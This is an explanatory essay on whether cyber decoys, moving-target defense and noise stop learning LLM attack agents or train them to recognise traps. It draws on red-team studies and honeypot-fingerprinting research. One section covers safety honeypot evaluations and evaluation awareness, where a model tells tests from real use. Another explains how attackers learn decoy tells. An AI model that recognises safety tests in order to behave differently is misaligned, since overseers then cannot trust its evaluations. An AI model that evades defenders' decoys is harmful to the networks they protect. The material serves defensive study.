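# Whether decoys, moving targets and noise stop learning AI agents or teach them to spot tests

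## What the defenses are and how an attacker learns from them

Cyber deception misleads intruders in computer systems so that they act in ways that help the defender. Its best-known tool is the honeypot, a fake system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Honeypots go back to at least the 1980s, according to *SoK*, a 2025 review of the field by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants to put out two million pieces of fake data in a national pilot, Infosecurity Magazine reports in *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. Two related methods need no fake system. Moving-target defense keeps changing the real system, and noise injection adds randomness to what an intruder can observe.

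For most of this history the intruder was a person or a fixed script. It can now be an LLM agent, a large language model that acts in a loop, reading the result of its last action and choosing the next. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARTEX, an open-source framework that coordinates several such agents in an attack, came out in July 2026 and that criminals and spies were using it by late August. An LLM agent can be an adaptive attacker, one that changes its method in response to the defense it meets. Security researchers disagree about how decoys, moving targets and noise affect such an attacker.

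### A password file with one false entry

Suppose an LLM agent has got into a company's network and is looking for customer records. On a shared drive it finds a file of twelve user names with their passwords. Eleven open real accounts, but the security team made up the twelfth, and no employee has any reason to try it. If the agent tries it, an alarm goes off, and the team learns that someone is inside and which file they have read.

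The false entry is a decoy, a fake asset that a defender plants for an attacker to find and use. Because it is a piece of data, it is also a honeytoken, or canary. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, recommends such decoys as a cheap early-warning system. Besides fake passwords, honeytokens include fake user accounts, files and database records, according to *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating them. The paper also describes honeywords, which are decoy passwords stored among the real ones in a password database. A thief who steals and cracks the database cannot find out which passwords are false without setting off an alert.

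Now suppose the twelfth password does open a server that looks like the customer database but holds invented customers. That server is a honeypot, a decoy system or service with no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspect. According to Bridges and colleagues, honeypots are meant to keep attackers busy and away from real machines, and to help the defender learn sooner that a breach has happened and how the attacker works. How well a honeypot does either depends on how real it looks. A "low-interaction" honeypot simulates almost everything, which makes it safe and quick to set up but leaves many tells, observable differences between a decoy and the real thing. A "high-interaction" honeypot is generally a real system that the defender monitors, which makes it more convincing but riskier to run.

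The alarm is useful only if honest users stay away from the decoy, and software assistants don't always do so. In one run of an experiment in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), an AI agent doing legitimate work picked up the planted credential instead of its own and was locked out.

The company could also leave the password file alone and change what it refers to. If the passwords expire every hour and the servers keep moving to new network addresses, the file may be useless before the agent has finished with it. This is moving-target defense: repeatedly changing a system's addresses, software or layout so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. A glossary entry from the US standards agency, NIST's *moving target defense*, gives the purpose as raising the attacker's uncertainty and costs and shortening the time in which an attack can work. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in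 *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, compare it to the shell game, in which a player must guess which cup hides the pea after the operator has moved the cups. Anyone designing such a defense has to decide what to move, how, and when. Cho and colleagues also point out that, strictly speaking, a moving target involves no lie. The new address is the true address. (The two research communities have not settled this between them, and each tends to file the other's subject under its own.)

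Noise injection means adding randomness to inputs, outputs, data or a model's internals, to disrupt an attacker or to probe a model. In the scene, the login server might answer after a random delay, or the customer database might hold thousands of extra, useless records. NIST's guide to resilient systems gives an example similar to the database one, in which useless but valid data in a store forces the attacker to copy and analyze more before taking the next step.

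MITRE's glossary *Key Terms* (2022), from an American non-profit that catalogs attackers' methods, distinguishes deception that aims to leave the target unsure what is true from deception that aims to make the target confident of something false. Noise creates uncertainty, while a good honeypot creates false confidence, though the mere rumor of honeypots on a network may also create doubt.

None of these measures removes the eleven real passwords from the shared drive. Removing them would be hardening, which fixes the real weakness instead of deceiving whoever looks for it. When an experiment tests a defense that combines deception and hardening, the hardening may account for all of its success.

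### The loop, and where a lesson can stay

An LLM agent starts with a goal and instructions in its context, the text the model reads before each step. The model produces an action, such as a command to list the files on a drive. Software around the model carries out the command and adds the output to the context. The model then reads the longer text and produces another action, and this repeats until the agent reaches its goal or runs out of budget. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such agents with fixed scripts, which may keep working on a decoy after selecting it. An agent can treat signs of deception as a reason to stop and use its remaining budget elsewhere.

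*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) represents the record of a run as a sequence of observations and actions, (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …), followed by feedback that may be a number or text. The probability that the agent takes action a at a given step is P(a | c, θ), where c is the context and θ is the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. If the tools stay the same, experience can change the agent's behavior only by changing c or θ. The context includes both what has accumulated during this attack and what somebody put there before it began, and these two parts have very different lifetimes. A lesson about decoys can therefore stay in three places, the weights and the two parts of the context.

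Keeping a lesson in the context of one attack takes no extra work. If the agent tries a twelfth password and the server then refuses all its further requests, the refusal becomes part of the text on which the agent's next action depends. No one has to score the attempt. But the agent does have to see some consequence, and the defender has a good deal of control over what it sees. The alarm from a honeytoken goes to the security team, and if the team watches quietly, the agent gets no sign of its mistake to learn from. Worse for the attacker, the agent may learn something false, because false observations enter the context by the same route as true ones, as *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) points out. The lesson, right or wrong, disappears when the attack ends unless something carries it over.

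Agents can use written notes to carry what they learn from one task to the next. In *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a second agent reads the record of a failed task, looks for the cause and writes a short lesson, such as "incorrect date format used in API call". The lesson goes into a long-term store. When a later task resembles the old one, a similarity search finds the lesson and places it at the front of the context. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) examines agents that go further and rewrite their own system prompts, skill files and even the code that controls them, all with the weights frozen. This case differs from the previous one in that the text persists after the task. *ENGRAM* (2026), which sorts methods of agent learning, counts stored experience, skills and prompts as memory but excludes scratch notes that serve a single task.

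This kind of learning needs more informative feedback, because somebody or something has to work out why an attack failed. An agent that loses its connection ten minutes after using a planted password may blame the password, its noisy scanning, or a network fault, and a note with the wrong diagnosis will mislead every attack that uses it. An attacker can avoid this problem by using what other people have learned. Researchers publish methods for recognizing common honeypots, and the attacker can put these in the prompt before the agent has met a single decoy. Cordeiro and colleagues found that adding such knowledge to the prompt raised correct identification of honeypots from 19% to 97%. An attacker can do this with a rented model and no training.

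Weights are the most durable place and the most demanding one. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, studied agents that learn on the job from ordinary tasks such as fixing software and querying databases, and their set-up shows what training needs. The agent makes 16 parallel attempts at a task, and a grader gives each attempt a reward. One of their training methods, a form of reinforcement learning known as GRPO, then computes for each attempt

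Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

the attempt's reward minus the average for the round. The update makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Because of that subtraction, the agent learns only from rounds in which the 16 attempts earn different rewards. If all 16 fall for the decoy and earn the same reward, or all 16 avoid it and do equally well, every Aᵢ is zero. The grader also needs a record of which assets are fake, because counting the planted password as a find would train the agent to go after decoys. A real victim does not provide that record, so an attacker who wants to train against decoys probably needs a practice network, whose builder knows which assets are real.

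Cost is the other obstacle. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* calls retraining after every session prohibitively expensive and says that training on a handful of recent interactions tends to erode a model's general abilities. In the comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, replaying past attempts in the context produced most of the gain, and training added a little more. Replay also led agents to skip checks on the current task, which could hurt an attacker if the network has changed since those attempts were recorded.

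### Four meanings of "it works"

A claim that a defense works against AI attackers can mean several things. It can mean fewer real compromises, which are successful attacks on the genuine target rather than on a decoy or copy. It can also mean that attacks take more time or money, or that they are detected earlier. The most ambitious claim is that the defense causes a lasting loss of ability, so that the agent, or its successor with the same notes and weights, is worse at attacking the next network than it would otherwise have been.

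The first three have close counterparts in the NIST guide, which lists preventing harm, delaying an attacker, raising the attacker's effort and detecting the attack as separate effects. The guide warns that its analysis cannot establish how strongly any of them will affect a given attacker. It has no close counterpart for lasting loss of ability. The nearest is a temporary setback, when the defender deletes the attacker's malicious software and the attacker must do without it for a while. A defender cannot delete an agent's skill, because it is stored in weights and files on the attacker's own machines.

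A defense can do well on one measure and badly on another. In Ghifiardi's main experiment, closing the leak alone stopped every theft. Planting a false key where the leak had been identified and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions, but there were no thefts left for it to prevent, so the result does not show that decoys never prevent anything. In one of Ferguson-Walter's case studies, human intruders who had read the decoy system's user guide avoided setting off alarms, but only by going back to slower methods, so the decoys slowed them down without detecting them.

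Roh and colleagues' results show most clearly why the fourth measure should be kept separate. Their defense sends every later request from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the website. This protected the real website but did not make the agent less dangerous. Real compromises by ARTEX fell from 20 of 40 tasks to none, but its attack still succeeded on the copy in about half of its runs against the defense.

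The measures can also conflict because of the feedback they give the attacker. Cutting off an attacker as soon as it uses a planted key limits the damage, but it also makes it very easy for an adaptive attacker to tell which action was the mistake. Letting the attacker continue inside a convincing copy of the system hides the mistake, but the defender has to run the copy, and the agent has hours to notice signs that it is fake.

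### Honeypots for AI models

AI safety researchers also set traps for the models they test. A honeypot evaluation gives a model a staged chance to misbehave and records whether the model takes it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of a prompt that looks identical to a real opportunity for the model to copy its own weights to an outside server. A model with hidden goals would have a strong incentive to try. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) also uses the term "honeypots" for test environments built to expose how a model really behaves.

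The borrowed word is apt because in both cases somebody stages an opportunity that a well-behaved party would leave alone, watches what happens, and relies on the target being unable to tell it from a real one. But an intruder who ignores a decoy sets off no alarm, whereas a model that ignores the bait in an evaluation gets a pass, even though it may have behaved well or only recognized the test. The model's developer also holds the weights, knows which scenarios were staged, and can train on the results, so the feedback that an attacker on a real network struggles to get is available from the start.

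Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, whether or not it says it suspects a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), testing assumes that a model's behavior under test is informative about its behavior in deployment, and this assumption can fail if the model responds to cues that it is being tested. The ability is hard to measure because, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes, asking a model whether it is being tested suggests that it is. An agent may also call something a trap and still fail to avoid it. The recognition–action gap is the difference between how often an agent says something is a trap and how often it avoids it.

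One view is that decoys, moving targets and noise hold back even attackers that learn, because these defenses withhold or falsify the feedback needed for learning and make whatever attackers do learn go out of date. The other view is that every encounter with them is practice in telling fake from real, so attackers, and the models under test, eventually learn to recognize the traps.

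## The case that deception stops attackers who learn

Defenders who use deception can accept that attackers learn and still expect it to work, for two reasons. First, legitimate users don't touch decoys, so defenders can act on a single touch, before the attacker has learned much. Second, if decoys look exactly like real assets, an attacker can learn from experience how common decoys are but not which assets are decoys. Both arguments are valid, but their premises are open to question, and some are easier to accept for human intruders than for software.

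### One touch is enough

Most intrusion alarms are false because honest activity vastly outnumbers hostile activity. In an invented example, one network session in 10,000 is hostile, and a conventional detector flags 90% of hostile sessions and 1% of honest ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the sessions it flags are hostile. If only 20% of intruders open a decoy file on the same network, but honest users open it by accident in just one session in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. The decoy misses most intruders, but it is still the more useful alarm because a small team can investigate every alert it raises.

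The problem is worst when intruders log in with stolen passwords and use the administrative tools already on the machine. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had this case in mind when it published its first detailed guide to decoys in September 2026. Decoys don't have to tell such intruders from ordinary staff, which conventional monitoring struggles to do, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*.

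If the security team cuts off an intruder within a minute of the alarm, it loses its way in and learns only that one password on one network was planted. The defender can replace that password the same day. That knowledge helps the attacker on other networks only if planted passwords have some feature in common.

Working fast makes matters worse for the attacker, because it touches more. An agent that tries five of the twelve passwords from the earlier example, in random order, has a 42% chance of hitting the false one. In a network where half of a hundred machines are decoys, an agent that picks five at random hits at least one decoy 97% of the time. In an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the AI made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second, as Zeltser (2026) recalls in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*

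The weak point of this argument is that honest users can also set off the decoy. If software assistants open the decoy file by mistake in one session in 1,000 rather than one in 100,000, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine and it loses most of its advantage over the conventional detector. One assistant did make this mistake in Ghifiardi's experiment, which is a reason to take the risk seriously.

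### What experience can teach

Let p be the share of decoys among the assets an attacker is considering, and let x be everything it can observe about one of them before committing itself: the name, the address, the age of the files, the speed of the replies. Write h(x) for how often decoys look like x and r(x) for how often real assets do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an asset which looks like x is a decoy is

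P(decoy | x) = p·h(x) / [p·h(x) + (1 − p)·r(x)].

If decoys are indistinguishable from real systems, h(x) equals r(x) for every x, the two cancel, and the probability is p whatever the attacker sees. However many labeled examples the attacker studies, and whatever learning method it uses, it can't find a rule that beats always guessing the more common kind.

The attacker can learn p fairly quickly. If a fifth of the assets are decoys, an attacker that touches a hundred at random and learns whether each is a decoy can estimate p with a standard error of 0.04. Whether this knowledge helps the attacker depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

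### The share at which attacking stops paying

Let V be what a real asset is worth to the attacker, L what the attacker loses when a decoy exposes it, and c the cost of an attempt, which it pays either way. With probability 1 − p the target is real and the attacker gains V. With probability p it is a decoy and the attacker loses L. An attacker that cares only about its average return should attack only if

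(1 − p)V − pL − c > 0.

Collecting the terms in p gives V − c > p(V + L), so attacking pays only while

p < (V − c) / (V + L).

With V = 10, L = 30 and c = 1, the limit is 9/40, or 0.225. Thirty decoys for every hundred real assets would be enough to keep the attacker away from all 130.

Under these premises, learning helps the defender. An attacker that initially expects few decoys gets caught several times, raises its estimate of p, and gives up once the estimate passes the limit, whereas a script that learns nothing carries on. If p is below the limit, the attacker learns that the odds are good, and the defender has to rely on the alarm.

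The answer depends heavily on L. A human criminal who is caught may lose months of preparation or go to prison. An LLM agent that its operator can restart in seconds has nothing of its own to lose, so L = 0 and the limit rises to 9/10. The defender would then need more than nine decoys for every real asset. That is impractical for servers but may be practical for database records or passwords, which cost almost nothing to make up.

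A defender can reply that L should include losses to the whole operation, not just to the agent. Eviction closes a way into the network that someone had to find or buy. If regaining access adds 5 to L, the limit falls to 9/15, or 0.6. L also includes the effort an attacker spends on a decoy before seeing through it. According to Zeltser, the US Army wants decoys that make AI-assisted attackers waste tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, on unimportant parts of the network. So L is probably above zero even for a disposable agent, but it could be small.

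Game theorists have studied this kind of choice as a signaling game, in which one player has private information and the other must act after seeing only a signal. Such games suit network defense, according to *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025), because they handle information that only one side has. In *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security*, Carroll and Grosu (2011) let the defender disguise a honeypot as a normal system or a normal system as a honeypot. They look for perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone and the attacker's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule. When every system sends the same signal, the attacker learns nothing from it and does best to follow the engagement rule above.

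Defenders can counter attackers who learn to recognize honeypots by disguising real systems as honeypots. If attackers discover that honeypots have some odd feature, the defender doesn't have to remove it. The defender can instead add it to real machines until r(x) matches h(x), so that the feature no longer helps attackers tell the two apart.

### Professional intruders in a network half full of decoys

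The best evidence on people comes from the Tularosa study of professional red-teamers, whom organizations hire to attack their networks and report the weak points. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues designed the study and believed it was the largest ever run on such professionals. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyzed the attacks in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. Of the 139 participants, 123 had usable data. Each spent a day alone attacking a private copy of the same simulated network of 50 real machines.

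The experiment had a two-by-two design. Half the groups faced a network that also held 50 decoys, and half read a line in their instructions saying the network might contain deception. The decoys were crude, in that they answered scans much as real machines would but every attack on them failed. EternalBlue, in the table, is a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, and the designers had left several machines vulnerable to it.

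| Group | People | Successful exploits reported (mean) | EternalBlue attempts detected on real machines (mean) | People who took valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

Decoys made a clear difference. People who faced them reported significantly fewer successful exploits, and more than half of the commands they aimed at a particular address went to a decoy. The difference in stolen files, 13 people against 6, just missed statistical significance. (The paper also gives pooled means for successful exploits of 6.5 without decoys and 1.4 with them, and 1.4 cannot be the average of 2.3 and 1.9. Perhaps the removal of outliers explains it.)

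The results for people who had been warned about the deception are the most relevant to an attacker that learns. The warning did not help them, which suggests that deception doesn't depend on surprise. The warned group facing decoys made the fewest attempts on real machines. They aimed their attack software at decoys twice as often as the unwarned group did (3.4 times against 1.7) and set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes rather than 21. Some had apparently gone looking for the deception, and one said afterward that it had wasted a lot of their time.

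However, only 11 of the warned people ever tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a further sign that the warned group made less progress. But the warning may also have taught people to leave suspicious machines alone at the login stage, where it matters. The study can't separate these two explanations.

Telling participants about deception when no decoys were present had no statistically significant effect. Reported exploits fell from 8.4 to 4.8, but with groups of this size the drop could be due to chance. Some of these participants did blame their failures on decoys that did not exist. The researchers suspect that their simulated network lacked the ordinary faults and mistakes that a nervous intruder could take for traps. A rumor of honeypots may therefore have more effect on a real network, but the experiment did not measure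 this.

The argument about experience requires decoys to be indistinguishable from real machines, and they nearly were for these participants on that day. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and the same person also mistook several real machines for fakes, reporting that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." These decoys only answered scans, and more convincing ones should be harder to spot.

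The alarm results are less impressive than they sound, because a single packet sent to a decoy triggered an alarm. Every participant who faced decoys set one off before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, but anyone who scans a network that is half decoys will send them thousands of packets. The groups averaged more than 12,000 alarms per person. A real security team would learn early that somebody was scanning, which is useful, but legitimate scanning tools would set off the same alarm.

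No defender was watching live, and nobody was thrown out or punished, so L, the loss from capture, was close to zero. With p at 0.5, the engagement rule predicts that people will keep attacking, and they did. Tularosa therefore measured wasted effort rather than deterrence. It also gave each person only one day on one network, although more than half of them said a typical job lasts a week or longer. Nobody came back for a second attempt with notes from the first. The researchers expect some well-resourced groups to work out how to avoid decoys, and they call security an arms race that deception does not end.

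Two other experiments support the finding that decoys waste effort. In one that Ferguson-Walter and colleagues cite for comparison, software intercepted intruders' commands and returned false output. Fewer of the deceived participants finished the task, and those who did took longer, though none knew about the deception. In the original Honeyquest study, Kahlhofer and colleagues (2024) used a questionnaire instead of a live network. They showed 47 people pieces of text such as configuration files, some with traps and some with true weaknesses, and asked what they would attack. Traps cut the chance of finding a true weakness by about 22% on average.

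The Honeyquest figure suggests that decoys can distract attackers even when there is no alarm to fear and no machine to break into. But it comes from people reading text and answering a questionnaire, where their answers had no consequences. AI models may fall for decoys more often than people do. Chee (2026) reports in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* that the security company Horizon3 found 21 models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers.

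### What the official bodies have and have not established

The British pilot, run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), involves 121 organizations and 14 suppliers. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC collects evidence on cyber deception*, the NCSC set out to learn whether decoys help uncover intruders already inside, whether they keep catching new ones, and whether attackers behave differently when they know that a whole country uses decoys. The third question is close to the Tularosa question, but at national scale.

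The NCSC has reported some evidence that attackers lose confidence when they know a company runs honeypots. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 90% of organizations would still rather keep their use secret. If the NCSC's evidence and the Tularosa study are right, many of them are giving up a benefit by not issuing a general warning. Telling attackers which product is in use and where is very different, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect that much detail to make decoys less effective.

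The trials show that many organizations can and want to deploy decoys, but not yet how many real compromises the decoys prevent. The NCSC's first finding was that outcome-based measures are hard to produce. It also found that badly configured tools may miss attackers, give a false sense of security, or let intruders into the network.

CISA's 22-page guide offers voluntary advice based on professional judgment rather than an experiment. It grew out of discussions with the agency's own threat hunters and penetration testers, an official told Starks (2026) in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*. The guide concentrates on honeytokens inside an organization's own network, which it rates as low in complexity, compared with medium to high for honeypots.

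The guide gives modest examples, such as a fake administrator's password that nobody should ever use or a bogus spreadsheet on a monitored shared drive. Zorz (2026), in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys*, describes a worked scenario in which a medium-sized water company decides where to put its decoys and then tests them with simulated attacks. Teams can do most of this with tools they already own.

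CISA borrows three goals from MITRE: detecting intruders, disrupting them, and drawing them into a controlled environment to study them. Its practical advice covers only detection, and it treats the study of live intruders as a later step for teams with isolated systems and skilled staff. CISA's endorsement therefore supports the argument that decoys work as alarms much more than the claim that a learning attacker never catches up. The guide's advice to keep testing and refining decoys also seems to count against that claim.

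A decoy is one more thing on the network that an attacker might use, a risk that the engagement rule leaves out. Both the guide and NIST's catalog of security controls address it. CISA warns designers not to let decoys become a route to real systems. The NIST control on decoys, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *SC-26*, calls for isolation so that malicious code does not spread from the decoy to the organization's own machines.

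### If it works, why do so few organizations use it?

Deception is an old technique, but it has stayed a minor practice. If decoys gave such good alarms at such low cost, security teams should have adopted them more widely by now. Zeltser, who likes the technology and has watched several waves of it come and go, has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require it. Analysts had reservations too. One at Forrester said in 2018 that companies saw deception as one more thing on the network to deal with, and in 2019 one at Gartner told buyers to check suppliers' claims about how many hours of upkeep it takes. Larger companies later bought four of the five suppliers that another analyst had picked out in 2021.

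These complaints are about the attention and labor that decoys require, which security teams are always short of. None is that intruders saw through the decoys, so the complaints weaken the claim that decoys work "cheaply" more than the claim that they raise an alarm. Honeytokens address the complaints better than honeypots do, which is probably why CISA starts with honeytokens.

Zeltser also sees reasons why deception might matter more now. AI finds software flaws faster than organizations can patch them, so more intruders will get in, and decoys can reveal those who exploit an unpatched flaw. AI-run attacks also leave less time to respond. But Zeltser doubts that deception will become standard this time either, because the surge in AI-related work also competes for defenders' attention. The most confident forecast comes from Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, who told reporters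 that well-placed deception with a quick response can "render AI attackers completely obsolete." Antani's company sells security, and at the same briefing he conceded that a capable attacker may still recognize the deception.

Much of the evidence on how intruders respond to decoys was gathered while few networks had them and attackers had little reason to learn what they look like. If decoys become as common as the NCSC and CISA hope, attackers will have more reason to learn, and that evidence may no longer support the case for deception as well.

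### If decoys have tells, or capture costs nothing

Pawlick and Zhu point out in *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (2017) that ordinary signaling games assume the receiver cannot detect a lie. Their model gives the receiver some probability of detecting it. In *Deception by Design* (2015), they had asked how honeypot design should change once attackers can recognize honeypots.

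Even an imperfect tell can remove the deterrent. With V = 10, L = 30 and c = 1 as before, suppose 30% of the assets are decoys. That is above the limit of 22.5%, so an attacker that cannot distinguish them from real assets stays away. Then suppose a tell appears on 80% of the decoys and, by coincidence, on 10% of the real assets, and the attacker skips everything that has it. Only 8.7% of the remaining assets are decoys, and each attempt gains the attacker about 5.5 on average, so attacking is worthwhile again.

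The premise that made h(x) equal to r(x) no longer holds. The attacker can now learn from experience which assets to avoid, as well as how many there are. The alarm is still reliable when it goes off, but it goes off less often because the chance of hitting a decoy has fallen from 30% to under 9% per attempt. Intruders who still hit decoys will tend to be those who have not learned how to recognize them.

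If attackers cannot tell decoys from real assets but lose nothing when an agent is caught, the decoys still raise alarms and the attackers still do not know which assets are fake. The decoys fail to deter them, however, because they will tolerate almost any share of decoys. Evicting an agent also no longer ends the attack, because the operator sends another and the defender has to keep catching them.

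The defender's position is worst when both premises fail. An agent with nothing to lose can touch decoys on purpose. Each attempt costs it c and returns one labeled example if the defender's reaction reveals which asset was fake. A few dozen examples would probably be enough to find a tell as strong as the one above.

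## The case that deception trains its targets

The argument that decoys give attackers practice has three steps. An attacker who identifies a decoy gains a labeled example, an observation paired with the right answer. With enough examples, the attacker can learn any lasting difference between decoys and real systems. Attackers can also share what they learn, while most decoys stay as their owners first set them up.

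This learning takes place over many attacks. The Tularosa study gave each person one day on one network, so its finding that hardly anyone could spot the decoys doesn't count against the argument.

### Where the labels come from

An agent that tries the planted password and loses its connection can label that entry in the file as a decoy. It can label the passwords that open real accounts as genuine, and it needs both kinds of label to learn how decoys differ from real passwords. But one network yields few examples of decoys, and some of the labels will be wrong because connections fail for many reasons.

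Attackers can get better training examples from the honeypot software itself. Many honeypots are free software, so anyone can install one next to the program it imitates and compare the two. This gives attackers correctly labelled examples without alerting a defender. A defender who watches quietly can deny feedback to an intruder on the network, but this doesn't stop an intruder who has already studied the same product at home. A decoy that a company writes for itself is much safer in this respect.

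### How many observations it takes

Suppose a tell appears in a share h of decoys and a share r of real systems. By Bayes' rule, seeing the tell multiplies the odds that a system is a decoy by h/r, and not seeing it multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − r). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If the system is in fact a decoy, one observation adds on average

D = h ln(h/r) + (1 − h) ln[(1 − h)/(1 − r)]

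to the logarithm of the odds. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. An attacker who starts at even odds and wants odds of 100 to 1 needs about ln(100)/D observations, where ln(100) is about 4.6.

| Tell appears in | D | Observations to reach 100 to 1 | Labeled examples to find the tell among 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of decoys, 50% of real systems | 0.020 | about 229 | about 2,300 |
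| 80% of decoys, 10% of real systems | 1.36 | 3 or 4 | about 42 |
| 90% of decoys, 10% of real systems | 1.76 | about 3 | about 31 |

The observations have to be independent. If the tell is a fixed feature of a machine, such as its name, looking at the machine 229 times adds nothing after the first look. The attacker then needs other tells of similar strength, or a group of machines that it knows to be all of one kind. If the tell varies from one reply to the next, as speed does, the attacker can collect all its observations on one machine. (A defender can cover a difference in speed with random delays, though an attacker may be able to average them out.)

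The observation counts also assume that the attacker already knows what the tell is and how common it is on each side. Finding the tell also takes labeled examples, and more of them. If the attacker has a list of 1,000 features, one of which is a tell, each feature starts at odds of about 1 to 1,000. Reaching 100 to 1 then takes evidence of ln(100,000), or 11.5, instead of 4.6. Each example also provides less evidence, because the tell has to be distinguished from features that are equally common in both groups. For a tell found in 90% of one group and 10% of the other, compared with a feature found in 50% of both, the evidence per example falls from 1.76 to 0.37. The last column of the table follows from this, for equal numbers of decoys and real systems, and is a rough estimate that treats the features as unrelated.

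A few dozen examples are probably enough to learn to recognize a crude decoy, and a busy attacker could collect that many from victims. Recognizing a well-made decoy takes thousands. Few attackers will collect that many from victims, but a program comparing two pieces of software on the attacker's own computer can gather them in an afternoon.

Attackers also rarely need to be as sure as 100 to 1. In the previous section's example, attacking became worthwhile again once attackers skipped every asset that showed an 80% tell.

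### Two decades of fingerprinting honeypots

Once one person finds a tell, everyone else can learn it from a paper, a scanning tool or a list of addresses to avoid. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that a passage in the prompt is enough to teach it to an LLM agent, and a developer could also train it into a model's weights. Defenders have to fix each honeypot separately, so a published tell goes on exposing the unpatched ones even if it stops working on the rest.

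Security researchers call the search for such tells fingerprinting, and it is nearly as old as modern honeypots. Honeyd, which Niels Provos developed in 2004, imitated whole computers and disguised them from common scanning tools. Bridges and colleagues report that other researchers quickly found new inconsistencies. Kippo, a honeypot that imitates a server for remote logins, went through the same cycle. One tell became public in May 2014 and was removed in later versions, but the SANS Technology Institute, a security training body, reported that year that attackers were using another. Kippo's author later recommended a successor, Cowrie, whose developers keep adding features to make it harder to spot.

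*Bitter Harvest* (Vetterl and Clayton, 2018) showed that patches of this kind missed the underlying problem. Simple honeypots use existing code for the basic exchange of messages and add their imitation on top. This code follows the published standards, but the standards leave many details open, and real servers implement those details differently. An attacker can therefore notice a difference before the imitation begins.

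To find differences between honeypots and real servers, Vetterl and Clayton sent both the same test messages, nearly 158 million for the remote-login protocol alone, and measured how similar the replies were. For each protocol, they picked the message that best distinguished the two and sent it across most of the internet. Their latest scans identified 7,605 honeypots of nine types. In effect, this was an automated search through many features, with perfect labels, for the one that gave the strongest evidence of which was which.

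For remote-login honeypots, the estimated rates of false alarms and misses are about 1.8% each, at the setting where the two are equal. Nobody publishes a list of honeypots to check against, so the estimate relies on the assumption that the scan found them all.

The scans also showed how slowly owners update their honeypots. Of 758 remaining copies of Kippo, 546, or 72%, still had the tell published 44 months earlier. Many of these were probably forgotten machines, since Kippo's development had stopped in 2015, and the outdated copies made up only a fifth of the remote-login honeypots in the scan. Owners of Cowrie, which was under active development, did better, but only 53% had the improvements from seven months before. About a fifth of all the remote-login honeypots shared an identification key that should be unique, so recognizing one could expose the others with the same key.

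Vetterl and Clayton began warning the developers in 2017, and by June 2018 Cowrie had fixed one of the problems. They argue that the only robust remedy is to build honeypots from exactly the same code as the systems they imitate. They modified the real remote-login software to work with Cowrie so that the honeypot's replies would no longer differ from the real system's.

Later scans found more. Bridges and colleagues describe one that used 20 signatures to find over 19,000 honeypots, and *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis, 2021) reports 21,855. The scans used different methods and missed any honeypots they couldn't recognize, so the rising counts don't show that the problem is growing. There is now more research on recognizing honeypots and hiding them better, and *A Review of Honeypots* (2026) draws on 64 papers that address this for simple and medium-complexity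 honeypots.

It is less clear how much of this criminals have learned. They have a reason to learn it, since a census that Cordeiro and colleagues cite classified about one in five apparent industrial control systems on the internet as honeypots or otherwise anomalous. Srinivasa and colleagues mention malware with a built-in list of addresses never to contact, such as those of known security agencies. OffSeq's *More Honeypot Fingerprinting Scans* describes attackers checking for honeypots in April 2026. The honeypot operators did not consider it critical to hide their systems, because many of them have changing addresses and mainly record mass scanning. The maintainer of another honeypot told Vetterl and Clayton that it still worked because Mirai, the malware it is meant to catch, doesn't look for honeypots.

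These honeypots were on the open internet, where messages from strangers are normal, and the probes left no meaningful entries in their logs. An intruder who sends the same probe inside a company's network risks setting off an alarm, so the scans are weaker evidence about the internal honeytokens that CISA recommends.

Vetterl and Clayton's work is also weak evidence that decoys train the attackers who fall for them, because the two researchers found the tells by comparing software in a laboratory. Their work does show that people can find lasting tells very efficiently, and that many owners leave known ones in place for years.

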